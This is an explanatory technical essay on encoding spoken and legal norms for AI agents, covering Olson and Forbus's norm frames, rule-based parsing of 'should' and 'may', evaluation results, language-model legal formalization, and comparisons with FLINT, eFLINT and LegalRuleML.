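The behaviour slot takes a conjunction of positive statements, so it cannot contain "not" or "or". Olson excludes them for tractability, meaning that the program should reach an answer in a reasonable time. In the 2024 calculus, an inference can depend on checking for exceptions across every weaker version of a context. If the language allowed "or", this check would never end, because a context would have infinitely many weaker versions. For example, "it is Monday" entails "it is Monday or it is raining", which entails "it is Monday or it is raining or Karli is abroad", and so on. The rules for norm frames use only norms that someone has stated, and the frames contain only conjunctions.

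Banning "not" from the behaviour slot does little to limit what a norm frame can express when the word would negate the whole behaviour. An obligation not to cook is the same as a prohibition on cooking, so a program can store the prohibition. Olson and colleagues justify the restriction this way in their 2024 paper.

But the rewriting doesn't help when only part of the behaviour is negative. In "Do not share my records without asking me first", Karli forbids sharing combined with not asking, and the second half can't be written positively. A programmer could instead store a general ban on sharing her records and a later permission to share them, whose context is that the agent has asked her. This translation is reasonable, but it goes further than her sentence, since Karli might still want to refuse after the agent asks.

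Filling the gap with negation as failure, so that "without asking" means the program can't prove it asked, would damage the entailment test. A plan that didn't mention asking would count as a plan to share without asking, and adding that the program asks would take the plan out of the norm's application grounds. At present, adding detail to a plan never takes it out of a norm's application grounds. Olson's proofs rely on this, because they use the assumption that if one description entails a second and the second entails a third, then the first entails the third.

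The lack of "or" matters mainly for obligations:

- "Do not tell my mother or my sister" is two prohibitions, so two frames can hold it.
- "You may tell my mother or my sister" is, as people normally mean it, two permissions.
- "You must tell my mother or my sister" is not two obligations, because telling one of them is enough.

Even the obligation is harmless in the 2026 system, which uses obligations only to decide what the agent is allowed to do. Two frames would correctly allow the agent to tell either woman. They would be wrong if a later version acted on its obligations, because the agent would then tell both.

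The published frames also contain no counts or deadlines. "You may tell at most two people" is hard to represent because the behaviour slot describes one act at a time, and the third disclosure fits the description as well as the first. The context could include the limit, as a condition that fewer than two people know, if the knowledge base could count them. "Tell my children by Friday" is harder to represent, because a context could keep the obligation active until Friday, but the norm would then lapse with no record that the agent had failed to tell them.

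### When a norm is active

The context slot uses the same entailment test to determine when a norm is active. A norm is active in a situation when a description of the situation entails the norm's context. Olson calls the set of these situations the norm's activation grounds. The ban on yelling in the library is active when someone is in the library. It is still active if that person is also wearing clothes, because "in the library and wearing clothes" entails "in the library".

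An act falls under a norm only if the act is in the norm's application grounds and the situation is in its activation grounds.

In SocialBot, the description of the situation is a conjunction of all the facts in the current conversation. The program adds its background knowledge, as it does in any entailment test, so a norm about Karli's husband can become active without anyone mentioning her marriage, as long as the marriage is in the knowledge base. A fact that is in neither place can't activate a norm, so if Karli's son falls asleep and nobody tells the program, a norm whose context is that he is asleep stays inactive.

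Running two separate tests is a problem when a norm's slots share a variable, such as `?hubby` in Karli's permission about her prescriptions. If the behaviour test didn't reuse the match from the context test, it could match `?hubby` to someone other than the husband the context test found.

Olson's algorithm can avoid this because it returns values as well as true or false. If the context test finds that `?hubby` is Sam and passes this on, the behaviour test checks whether the recipient is Sam. The definition of entailment in the 2026 paper, however, covers only when one conjunction entails another. It omits values, the only thing that keeps Karli's permission from covering everybody.

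### What belongs in the context

Olson's test for the contents of the context slot is that they can be true before the contents of the behaviour slot are. This suits a program that consults norms when selecting an action, since it has to determine whether a norm is active before it acts.

The test affects how Olson writes locations. The natural event-style record of wearing shoes in public would attach the place to the wearing:

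`(eventOccursAt ?act ?place)`

But the wearing can't have a location before it happens. Olson therefore makes the location a fact about the person:

`(objectFoundInLocation ?agent ?place)`

Someone can be in public before putting on any shoes, so being in public can go in the context. The frame for smoking in a house follows the same pattern.

Keeping circumstances out of the behaviour slot also avoids a well-known puzzle, the Good Samaritan paradox, which the philosopher Arthur Prior published in 1958. Olson and Forbus give this version: it is obligatory that Jones help Smith, who has been robbed. If the whole sentence describes the obligatory behaviour, then the behaviour entails that Smith has been robbed. In standard deontic logic, whatever an obligatory thing entails is also obligatory. It follows that Smith ought to have been robbed. With the robbery in the context, the behaviour is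 only that Jones helps Smith, and the conclusion no longer follows. The robbery also passes Olson's test, since it happened before Jones arrived. (The 2026 rules would escape the paradox anyway, because they pass judgments only from general behaviours to more specific ones.)

The test also correctly excludes some "if" clauses from the context. Suppose Karli had said, "Don't cook peppers if the smell will wake my son." This has the grammar of a condition, but the waking comes after the cooking, so it can't be part of the context. The frame would have to describe a single behaviour, cooking peppers in a way that wakes him. To apply the norm, the program would have to predict the effects of its cooking and include them in the description of its plan.

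A statement must pass the test to go in the context slot, but passing does not settle where it should go. A spatula is plastic long before anyone cooks with it, so `(madeOf ?dev Plastic)` could go in the context, but Olson puts it in the behaviour. Sam was Karli's husband before anyone told him about her prescriptions, and Olson and colleagues put that in the context. Both statements describe a participant in the act, and nothing in the published definitions explains why the spatula's material belongs in one slot and the recipient's marriage in the other.

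For a single norm, it makes little difference whether a condition goes in the behaviour slot or the context slot, provided that the values of shared variables carry over. The choice can change the verdict when two norms conflict, because the rules for conflicts do not compare contexts the same way they compare behaviours.

### No context and an empty context

A frame with no context line has no effect, while one with an empty context is active all the time. Two steps in the rule for inferring permissions account for this:

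```
(context ?perm ?c1)
(entails ?c ?c1)
```

Here `?c` is the situation and `?perm` is a permission that Karli has stated. If the permission has no context line, the first step finds nothing and the rule fails. If the context line is `(and)`, the second step has nothing to prove, so it always succeeds. The rules for prohibitions and exceptions have the same two steps.

The difference makes sense if a missing line means that the program does not yet know the conditions, while `(and)` means that there are none. Acting on a permission whose conditions are unknown would be rash. But the rules also don't use a prohibition whose conditions are unknown, even though obeying it would be the cautious choice.

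The programs that turn sentences into frames fill the slot with a default when they find no context. Missing lines are therefore mostly a risk in frames that people write by hand, such as Olson's own frame for the plastic spatula, which forbids nothing as printed.

The rule's two steps also explain why a narrower context beside an empty one doesn't narrow the norm. The situation has to entail only one context, which can come from any line in the frame. While Karli's son is awake, the situation doesn't entail a context in which he is sleeping, but it still entails the empty context, `(and)`.

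Statements inside one conjunction combine as "and", while separate context lines combine as "or", so each new line can only make the norm active in more situations. This would be convenient for recording "when the door is open or when I call you", but a speaker who adds a condition usually wants the norm to be active in fewer situations.

| Context lines in the frame | When the rules use the norm |
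| --- | --- |
| None | Never |
| `(and)` | Always |
| A sleeping son | When the program can prove that he is asleep |
| `(and)` and a sleeping son | Always |

Deleting the empty line is easy to program, but it gives up the ability to handle changes of mind without editing or deleting stored norms, which Olson counts as an advantage of defeasible rules over earlier systems.

### Conditions and exceptions

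Olson's frame stores Karli's later remark, "I'm okay with it if my son is asleep", as a condition on her ban, although it is an exception. Beside the unconditional ban, the remark needs a second frame, with the same behaviour and these other slots:

```
(isa norm2 Norm)
(context norm2
  (and (sons Karli ?son)
       (doneBy ?sleep ?son)
       (isa ?sleep Sleeping)))
(evaluation norm2 Optional)
```

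While the son is asleep, both norms are active, and the later permission overrides the earlier ban under the published rules. While he is awake, only the ban is active.

Karli wants cooking allowed when her son is asleep and forbidden when he is awake. Two single frames besides Olson's might express this. One keeps only the permission, so that cooking is optional when the son is asleep. The other rephrases the exception as a condition, so that cooking is impermissible when he is awake. Whether either works depends on what the program assumes about acts that no active norm covers. Under permissive closure it assumes they are allowed, and under prohibitive closure it assumes they are forbidden.

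| Stored norms | Permissive closure: asleep / awake | Prohibitive closure: asleep / awake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impermissible when asleep (Olson's frame) | Forbidden / allowed | Forbidden / forbidden |
| Optional when asleep | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / forbidden |
| Impermissible when awake | Allowed / forbidden | Forbidden / forbidden |
| Impermissible always, then optional when asleep | Allowed / forbidden | Allowed / forbidden |

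Only the pair of frames is right under both assumptions. Olson's frame is wrong under both, and under permissive closure it gives the opposite of the right answer in both cases. Each of the other single frames is right under one assumption, where the default happens to supply the half of Karli's wishes that the frame leaves out.

A frame has only one evaluation. A condition can share a frame with a judgment because it only specifies where that judgment holds. An exception needs a second frame because it gives a different judgment for some of the same situations. As most people would understand it, "Do not cook peppers unless my son is asleep" forbids cooking peppers while the son is awake and permits it while he is asleep, so it needs two frames.

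Even in the right frame, the sleeping context is looser than Karli's words. It requires a sleeping event by a son of hers, but doesn't require that event to be happening now. If the knowledge base still held a record of last night's sleep, the program could prove the context this afternoon while the baby was awake. If Karli had two sons, the program could also prove it when only one was asleep. The frame works only if Karli has one son and the program removes facts about his sleep when he wakes up.

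Karli's wording can help a program tell an exception from a condition. "I'm okay with it" expresses a different evaluation from the one in the stored frame, so the remark should open a new frame. If she had said, "I only mean on weekdays", the remark would contain no new evaluation and would make sense only as a change to the existing norm. In that case, a frame that can grow over several remarks would be useful, provided that the program replaces the empty context instead of adding a second one beside it.

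## From a spoken sentence to a stored frame

Most programs that reason about norms require a person to write each norm in a formal language. Alcaraz (2026) notes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that this can severely limit where such programs are useful. Olson's program reads the norms from English instead. It is part of Companion, a system from Forbus's research group that combines reasoning, planning and language understanding.

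Companion handles "You should not eat in the library" in three stages. A parser turns the sentence into logical statements, hand-assigned scores help determine which sense of a word the speaker meant, and about fifty hand-written rules pick out the parts of the norm and build the frame.

### Parsing the sentence

The parser, CNLU, uses a lexicon that links English words to concepts in NextKB. It gives a name to each thing that the sentence mentions and describes how they are related:

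```
(performedBy eat7612 you7603)
(eventOccursAt eat7612 library7806)
```

Here `eat7612` is the eating, `you7603` is whoever does it and `library7806` is the place.

When a word is ambiguous, the parser records a list of its mutually exclusive meanings, called a choice set, without selecting one. For "eat", the choices include `EatingEvent` and `HavingAMeal`.

A norm has to be about something a person does or a state a person is in, so for "You can run in the park", the rules discard the sense of "run" that refers to the flow of a liquid. This requirement doesn't help with "eat", because both of its senses are actions. Olson therefore gave `HavingAMeal` a score of 20 and `EatingEvent` a score of 1. The program takes the highest-scoring choice that is consistent with its other choices.

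The scores affect what the norm covers. With these two, the program stores a ban on having a meal in the library. Eating a chocolate bar doesn't entail having a meal, so the ban wouldn't cover it, although the speaker surely meant it to.

### "Not" and "should"

The speaker hasn't claimed that anyone is eating in the library, so the program can't store the eating as a plain fact. CNLU deals with this by following Discourse Representation Theory, a linguistic theory in which a listener builds up a record of the conversation as each sentence arrives. The record consists of structures that list some objects and some statements about them. Companion stores each structure as a microtheory. "Not" and "should" each open a new structure inside the previous one:

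- The outer structure contains `not`, applied to the middle structure.
- The middle structure contains `oughtToDo`, applied to the inner structure.
- The inner structure contains the statements about eating in the library.

One of the rules looks for exactly this pattern. With clearer names for its variables, it is:

```
(<== (providesEvaluation ?sentence ?inner Impermissible)
     (ist-Information (DrsCaseFn ?sentence)
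                      (not (DrsCaseFn ?middle)))
     (ist-Information (DrsCaseFn ?middle)
                      (oughtToDo (DrsCaseFn ?inner))))
```

`ist-Information` means that a statement is true in a particular microtheory, and `DrsCaseFn` picks out the microtheory for a structure. In English, if `?sentence` negates a structure in which something ought to happen, then that thing is impermissible.

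The literal meaning of the nesting is wrong. Applying "not" to "ought to eat" gives ¬O(eat), which makes eating omissible, but English speakers use "You should not eat" to mean O(¬eat). The rule gives the right answer because Olson wrote it for this pattern, and other patterns need other rules. For instance, "Do not eat on the bus", a worked example in Olson and Forbus's 2021 paper, produces a `not` with no `oughtToDo` inside it.

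### Filling the slots

Seventeen of the rules find evaluations, twelve find behaviours and nine find contexts. The behaviour rule that Olson prints looks for an action and the person who does it. The context rule looks for the place and rewrites it as a fact about where the person is. Another set of rules then names the norm and fills its slots. For the library sentence, the result should be roughly this:

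```
(eventIntroducedNorm s1 norm3)
(isa norm3 Norm)
(context norm3
  (and (objectFoundInLocation ?you7603 ?context)
       (isa ?context LibrarySpace)))
(behavior norm3
  (and (isa ?eat7612 HavingAMeal)
       (doneBy ?eat7612 ?you7603)))
(evaluation norm3 Impermissible)
```

The rules have put a question mark in front of `you7603` and `eat7612`, which turns them into variables. "You" now means anybody, and "the library" means any library. This is reasonable for a rule of etiquette, but the program does the same with people's names. As Olson acknowledges, it would store "Karli should not eat in the library" as a norm for everyone.

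*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formalization sound if it admits only behaviours that the user intends to admit, and complete if it admits all of them. The ban on Karli becomes a ban on everyone, which is sound but incomplete because it also stops people the speaker did not want to stop. Treating a permission the same way is more dangerous. If "Karli may read my diary" became a permission for everyone, anyone could read the diary, and the frame would be unsound. No program can fully check for this, because only the speaker knows what they meant.

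### "Must", "should", "may" and "can"

Olson's rules translate the wording of a norm as follows:

| Wording | Example | Evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ought to, should, must | You should eat in the kitchen. | `Obligatory` |
| A bare command | Walk in the hallway. | `Obligatory` |
| Can, may | You may eat on the bus. | `Optional` |
| Ought not, should not, must not, cannot, do not | Do not talk during class. | `Impermissible` |

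The table leaves out "may not", which is a common way to forbid something. It also treats every "must" as a norm, although Olson notes that "must" can mean that something is a necessary means to an end. "You must take the lift to reach the library" is only advice about the building. Bare commands are not always obligations either, since "Have a biscuit" is usually an offer.

The most interesting entry is "may". In deontic logic, permission leaves open whether the behaviour is also obligatory, so the cautious translation would be `Permissible`. Olson argues for `Optional` on the basis of the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. Spelled out, the argument is:

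1. Whatever is obligatory is also permissible, so "must" is a stronger statement than "may".
2. A cooperative speaker says the strongest relevant thing that is true.
3. A speaker who says only "may" therefore doesn't believe that the behaviour is obligatory.
4. A behaviour that is permissible but not obligatory is optional.

We reason like this all the time. If someone says that some of the guests have left, we assume that others are still there.

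But suppose Karli says of her blood type, "You may share it." She hasn't thought about whether the agent should have a duty to share it with hospitals, but if asked, she would gladly say yes. The third step assumes that the speaker has considered the stronger statement and rejected it, which Karli has not. `Optional` would record her as believing that the agent is free to keep her blood type to itself, which she doesn't believe, so `Permissible` would be correct.

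Karli could also say, "You may share it, and in fact you must," which would be a contradiction if "may" meant "optional". So "not obligatory" is an inference that listeners normally draw from "may", and further information can cancel it. A frame that contains only `Optional` doesn't show which part the speaker said and which part the program inferred.

Whether "can" rules out an obligation makes no difference to a program that only needs to know whether it may act, but it did matter in Olson and Forbus's 2021 work. Their training sentences included "You can eat in the kitchen" and "You should eat in the kitchen". They treated these as conflicting evidence and made `Permissible` the correct answer. If "can" means "permissible" without ruling out an obligation, the sentences agree, and together they make eating in the kitchen obligatory.

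Questions work differently, as Olson points out. Someone who asks "Can I eat here?" wants to know whether eating is forbidden, not whether it is optional or obligatory, so "can" does mean "permissible". It should mean the same in the reply "Yes, you can eat here", which answers the question without suggesting anything about duties. But the rules apply to one sentence at a time, so this reply gets the same reading as the same words said unprompted.

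"You don't have to" is a harder case for the argument. Olson strengthens "may" using Grice's reasoning, but the example frame for "You don't have to wear shoes in public" uses `Omissible`, which is only the literal meaning. The same reasoning should apply here. "You must not wear shoes" is a stronger statement, so a speaker who says "You don't have to wear shoes" instead presumably doesn't think that shoes are forbidden, which makes them optional.

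There is a good practical reason to treat "permissible" and "omissible" differently, although Olson doesn't give it. Changing "permissible" to "optional" never allows the program to do anything new, whereas changing "omissible" to "optional" gives it a permission that the speaker didn't state and may not have intended. For example, if Karli says, "You don't have to tell everyone what I'm taking," she is probably asking the agent to stop.

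### Two experiments

Olson and Forbus tested the first version of the rules on 235 sentences, 100 of which stated norms. They wrote some of the norm sentences themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. The other 135 sentences came from four simplified Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as mathematics and Immanuel Kant, and from one-line stories written to resemble the norms, like "Karli yelled in the library."

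Olson later tested a new version, which produces the more detailed frames, on 105 sentences. Fifty were norms, again from etiquette books and websites, and Olson wrote the other 55. In the table, precision is the share of sentences the program identified as norms that were in fact norms. Recall is the share of the actual norms that it identified.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norms detected | 100 of 100 | 48 of 50 |
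| Other sentences rejected | 131 of 135 | 53 of 55 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The 2025 version missed two permissions, one to play songs at concerts and one to fart in the bathroom. It wrongly accepted "Jack was sleeping in the elevator" and "Jack was reading on the airplane." Olson suspects that the parser created a nested structure for "was", which the rules then wrongly treated as a modal.

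These are good scores on an easy test. Of the 50 norms in the 2025 set, 42 begin with "You" and a modal verb, and the other eight are commands. The 55 sentences that aren't norms are all in the past tense and have no modal verb. A program that checked only whether the first word was "You", "Do", "Walk" or "Wear" would classify all 105 sentences correctly. A harder test would include sentences such as "You must be tired" and "You may be right", which have modal verbs but don't state norms.

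Building the right frame is harder than detecting a norm. Olson checked the 48 frames by hand and judged them all correct. In this version, the rules extract only the type of action and the person who does it, so that result means less if a correct frame should contain more. For example, the frame for "Wear clothes at work" leaves out the clothes unless the type of action already includes them.

Olson also ran the program without the word-sense scores. It then detected all 50 norms, so the scores had ruled out the right parse for two of them. But the frames became less accurate, because the program chose unpredictably between senses such as `EatingEvent` and `HavingAMeal`. Because these choices were unpredictable, Olson gives no exact accuracy figure. Olson admits that the scores are arbitrary and suggests learning them from data or asking the speaker what they meant.

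The perfect score in 2021 on the 94 questions about stored norms also calls for some caution. Olson and Forbus wrote both the questions and the expected answers. The program read the questions with the same rules it had used to read the norms, so some mistakes would have cancelled out. If it had taken "eat" in the wrong sense both times, it would still have found the right frame.

In both experiments, the people who wrote the rules also chose or wrote the sentences and decided what counted as correct. The 2025 set had no separate test sentences, and Olson calls all 105 the training set. So the results show that the rules work on the kinds of sentence they were written for, but not how often a person talking to an agent would use such sentences.

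### Language models in place of rules

A language model doesn't need a separate rule for "should not". In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers used language models to translate norms, policies and laws into formal languages.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns traffic rules into the logic programming language Prolog and has a similar design to Olson's. The prompt lists four steps for the model: identify the participants and the modality, spell out the unstated facts of the scene, map the result to logic, and write the code.

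In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026), a model fills in a record with five slots and leaves a slot empty if the text doesn't supply a value. This distinguishes "unknown" from "unconditional". Olson's program loses that distinction when it fills a missing context with `(and)`. But each norm in the 2026 record has to be an obligation, a prohibition or a mixture of the two, so Karli's permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions would fit only as an exception to a prohibition.

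Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, compare language models with hand-written rules. They used part of an Australian code on how telecoms companies must handle complaints, divided into 22 short passages. The model had to write rules such as this one, in which `[P]` means "permitted":

`complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) => [P] closeComplaint(X)`

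In English, this means the company may close a complaint if the consumer consents. Dragoni and colleagues earlier processed the same text with a pipeline based on hand-written parsing rules. The table compares their results with one of the best language-model results, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that Horner and colleagues trained further on 44 other passages. Each pair of figures gives precision, then recall, measured against an expert's version.

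| | Hand-written rules | GPT-4o, trained further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms | 83%, 91% | 80%, 83% |
| Rules with the right conclusion | 80%, 92% | 91%, 79% |
| Rules right in full | 59%, 67% | 80%, 69% |

The language model wrote fewer wrong rules but was hardly better at finding all the right ones. It also labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, compared with 96% for the hand-written rules. The comparison is rough, because Horner and colleagues counted 52 rules in the expert's version and Dragoni and colleagues counted 36. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

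Most of the remaining errors had little to do with "must" or "may". One problem was inconsistent naming. The expert used the term `resolvable15Days` throughout, while the models also wrote `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`. A reasoner treats these as unrelated, so a rule about one doesn't apply to the others. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of terms the models had already used, they reused those terms more often, but in places where the terms didn't belong. Olson's rules avoid inconsistent naming by choosing from the concepts already in NextKB, and a language model restricted to the same concepts could too.

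The models also mishandled references between clauses. One clause lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models invented a term for this compliance but never used it when they translated those other clauses, so the condition could never be true and the rule had no effect. Some rules had conditions that were unnecessary, missing or wrong.

Similar errors occur in formalizations of other legal texts. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a study by Nguyen and colleagues of the EU's data protection law, in which most failures came from the choice of abstraction rather than faulty logic. Choosing between "eating" and "having a meal" is also a choice of abstraction. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), the first Prolog version of a US tax provision contained only one of the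 provision's two readings, so the program couldn't detect that the two sometimes give different results.

### Checking the translation

The weakest check is whether the code is grammatical. In a study cited in *Closing the Loop* (2026), GPT-4.1 passed this check 88.8% of the time when translating French tax law into Catala, a programming language for legislation. *DeonticBench* (2026), which includes hundreds of cases about statutes and airline rules, also requires the program to run and give the right answer. A program can meet these requirements and still contain the wrong rule. A frame that wrongly bans everyone from eating in the library gives the right answer when the question is about Karli.

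In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) check translations into logic without an answer key. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A formal tool tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tried this on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times more drift in meaning than rules that passed.

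A mistake in the first translation can still pass. If the model reads "You should not eat" as ¬O(eat), it may translate this back as "You don't have to eat", which becomes ¬O(eat) again. The two logical versions agree even though both are wrong.

Comparing the output with an expert's version is also problematic because experts disagree. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. Short sentences about libraries should cause less disagreement, but two careful people could still disagree about whether "may" means `Optional` or `Permissible`.

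### Coverage and traceability

Language models cover far more language than fifty rules can. The statutes in one part of *DeonticBench* average about 6,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas Olson's longest test sentences have fewer than a dozen words. But the evidence is still narrow. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviews 61 studies of legal retrieval and translation into code, 57 of which each tested the law of only one jurisdiction.

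The two approaches also fail differently. When a sentence fits none of Olson's rules, the program stores nothing. This is safe if the sentence was a permission and the program forbids whatever nobody has permitted. But if Karli has allowed the agent to share her records and then withdraws the permission in words the rules don't cover, the agent will go on sharing them. A language model is more likely to produce a frame for the withdrawal, but the frame may be wrong and still look reasonable.

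Hand-written rules are easier to trace. Each frame links to the sentence that introduced it, and a programmer can see which rule matched which part of the parse. If a rule translated "should not" as `Omissible`, the programmer could find the rule and fix it for every later sentence.

A language model can also link each rule to its source. Horner and colleagues have theirs label each rule with its clause number. It is harder to find out why the model chose one translation over another. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* has the model write a short explanation connecting the rule to the code, but the model generates this explanation too, so it could be wrong.

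Another method is to fill the slots with phrases copied directly from the source, so that a reader can compare each slot with the original words. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes this method for a legal language called FLINT. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds checks that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text.

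Karli's frame is easier to check than one taken from a statute, because the agent can read it back to her in English and ask whether that is what she meant.

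## How other systems record norms

A hospital might post this rule at the entrance to a ward: "Visitors may not photograph patients on the ward unless the patient consents." As a norm frame, the ban would look roughly like this:

```
(isa norm1 Norm)
(context norm1
  (and (isa ?visitor HospitalVisitor)
       (isa ?patient HospitalPatient)
       (isa ?ward HospitalWard)
       (objectFoundInLocation ?patient ?ward)))
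(behavior norm1
  (and (isa ?act Photographing)
       (doneBy ?act ?visitor)
       (objectActedOn ?act ?patient)))
(evaluation norm1 Impermissible)
```

The exception needs a second frame, with the evaluation `Optional` and a context that also requires `?patient` to have consented to a photograph by `?visitor`. If the variables carry over from context to behaviour, one patient's consent doesn't let a visitor photograph another patient.

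With both frames in a microtheory for the hospital, a program could work out whether a particular photograph is allowed and whose rule it is applying. But the frames don't record when the rule took effect, what happens to a visitor who breaks it, or how something a patient says can change what a visitor may do. Researchers working on law, software agents and robots have needed some of this information and included it in their representations.

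### Statute frames

According to *The Logical-Semantic Structure of Legislative Sentences*, most scholars agree that a legal norm has at least three elements: a modality such as "must" or "may", a subject whom the norm addresses, and an act. The norm frame has no separate slot for the subject, so the visitor appears only as a variable in the other slots.

Van Kralingen, Visser and colleagues (1999), in *A principled approach to developing legal knowledge systems*, describe a template for statutes that they also call a norm frame. It has eight slots, which the ward rule would fill like this:

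| Slot | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Norm identifier | ward-1 |
| Norm type | Norm of conduct |
| Promulgation | Ward rules, rule 1 |
| Scope | Ward rules |
| Conditions of application | The patient has not consented |
| Subject | Visitor |
| Legal modality | Ought not |
| Act identifier | photograph-patient |

"Promulgation" means the source of the norm, such as an article in a statute, and "scope" means the norm's range of application. The last slot points to a separate act frame, which has fourteen slots. For the ward rule, the agent is a visitor, the act type is photographing and the location is the ward. Other slots hold the means, manner, time, aim, result and the agent's state of mind.

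Most of these details could also go in the behaviour slot of Olson's norm frame, which takes any conjunction of the knowledge base's predicates. But fourteen named slots remind whoever encodes a statute to look for each detail. A hospital might care about the aim, for instance, if it objected more to pictures for a newspaper than to pictures for the family.

The condition "has not consented" contains a "not", which Olson's frames exclude. Van Kralingen and colleagues faced the same kind of exception in their worked example, the lending rules of the Imperial College library. They added an article under which two of the rules do not apply to a borrower who has written permission from the Dean. They considered three ways to handle it:

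- Add "no written permission" to the conditions of each affected rule.
- Program the reasoner to hold back conclusions from those rules when the article applies.
- Have the program reason explicitly about which rules apply.

They chose to add the condition, which keeps each rule in one frame. But if the patient on the ward consents, the ban stops applying and no permission takes its place, so a program that forbids whatever nobody has permitted would still forbid the photograph.

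Van Kralingen and colleagues also have a rule of thumb that a provision should be added to an existing frame only if this changes no more than one slot, and otherwise gets a new frame. "Unless the patient consents" changes only the conditions. Karli's "I'm okay with it if my son is asleep" has both a condition and a judgment of its own, so the rule would correctly give it a new frame.

The norm type slot marks a distinction that Olson's frames lack. A norm of conduct governs how people behave, whereas a norm of competence concerns the power to create, change or apply norms. The modality of a power-conferring norm is "can", so a second frame for the ward could state that a patient *can* consent. Here "can" means that the patient, by consenting, changes what somebody else may do, whereas the "can" in "You can eat in the kitchen" only permits eating.

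In the library example, the program takes a description of a past case, divided into intervals of time, and lists who breached which norms. The frames can also support planning, because the formal version describes an event by what is true before and after it. Karli's agent only has to check one action before taking it, so dates are less useful to it.

### Consent as an act

In van Kralingen's frame for the ward rule, the patient appears only in the conditions and the description of the act, and is not identified as the person the rule protects. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld analysed law as relations between people, in which one person's duty corresponds to another's claim. FLINT, a language for legal experts, and eFLINT, its executable counterpart for programmers, follow this approach.

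FLINT has frames for acts, duties and facts. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* gives an act frame for helping to contract a marriage. The actor is a priest or other qualified cleric, the object is the attempted marriage, and the interested parties are the spouses. The act creates a valid marriage and terminates the attempt.

In eFLINT, each frame becomes a type declaration. The ward rule could be:

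```
Fact visitor
Fact patient
Fact consented Identified by patient * visitor

Act give-consent Actor patient Related to visitor
  Holds when patient
  Creates consented(patient, visitor)

Act photograph-on-ward Actor visitor Related to patient
  Holds when visitor
  Conditioned by consented(patient, visitor)
```

The last line makes consent a precondition for taking a photograph, and a visitor who takes one without it commits a violation. The patient's `give-consent` act creates the fact that satisfies this precondition. A third act could terminate that fact if the patient changed their mind. A norm frame can test whether a patient has consented, but it doesn't represent how consent arises or who can give it.

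A forbidden act in eFLINT still has its effects, just as an unauthorised photograph still exists. This lets a programmer attach consequences to the violation, such as a duty to delete the photograph. A duty has a holder (the visitor), a claimant (the patient) and conditions under which it counts as violated. In an example from the language's designers, an auctioneer who ends the bidding creates a duty for the highest bidder to pay.

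The auction example also shows how eFLINT separates physical acts from institutional ones. Raising a hand is a physical act that counts, in an auction room, as the institutional act of placing a bid. A condition on the physical act limits what people can do, while a condition on the institutional act limits what they are allowed to do. On the ward, tapping a phone screen is the physical act and photographing a patient is the regulated one. A program with norm frames would need background knowledge that links the two acts.

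eFLINT also lets the programmer choose how to handle missing information. If nobody has recorded whether a patient consented, eFLINT normally treats consent as not given. But if the programmer declares that type of fact "open", an unknown value causes an error instead. This seems better for consent, because the surrounding software could respond to the error by asking the patient.

The language has no clocks or probabilities yet. Its designers list eleven software systems that use it, one of which is an operational service.

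### A standard for exchanging legal rules

LegalRuleML is an XML format for passing legal rules between programs. The standards organisation OASIS publishes it, and OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) also uses a shorthand that is easier to read than the XML. In that style, the ward rule becomes two rules:

```
r1: visitor(X), patientOnWard(Y)
      => [FOR] photograph(X, Y)
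r2: visitor(X), patientOnWard(Y), consents(Y, X)
      => [PER] photograph(X, Y)
```

`[FOR]` means forbidden, `[PER]` means permitted, and the arrow marks a conclusion that normally holds. A separate line gives the second rule priority:

`<lrml:Override over="#r2" under="#r1"/>`

This pair is close to the two norm frames. OASIS distinguishes a weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition, from a strong permission, which is an explicit exception to one, like a sign that permits U-turns at a traffic light where they would otherwise be illegal. In these terms, `r2` is a strong permission, whereas under van Kralingen's single frame a consenting patient's visitor has only a weak one.

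LegalRuleML represents rules as objects with properties, as Olson's frames do, but it has many more properties. Each prohibition can name a bearer, to whom it is mainly directed, and an auxiliary party. A separate block can attach an authority, a jurisdiction, a legal source and dates to one rule or a collection of them.

Penalties can go in an ordered list:

`[FOR] photograph(X, Y), [OBL] deletePhoto(X, Y)`

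Here the obligation to delete the photograph takes effect only if the visitor violates the ban. The list can continue with a further obligation for a visitor who refuses to delete the photograph. A permission makes sense only at the end, because nobody can violate a permission, so nothing after it could take effect.

Penalty amounts also need dates, and old amounts must stay in the record, because a program has to apply the amount in force when the offence took place. OASIS gives the example of statutory damages that rise from $500 in 2000 to $750 in 2006 and $1,000 in 2010.

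LegalRuleML can also store rival interpretations of a text as alternatives, each linked to that text. For example, "on the ward" could describe where the patient is or where the visitor takes the photograph. The difference matters when a visitor in the garden photographs a patient through a ward window. The norm frame above forbids this because it requires only that the patient is on the ward.

The format doesn't require any one logic. An author can refer to an outside definition of a particular kind of obligation, for example, but a separate program has to do the reasoning.

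### Roles, deadlines and sanctions

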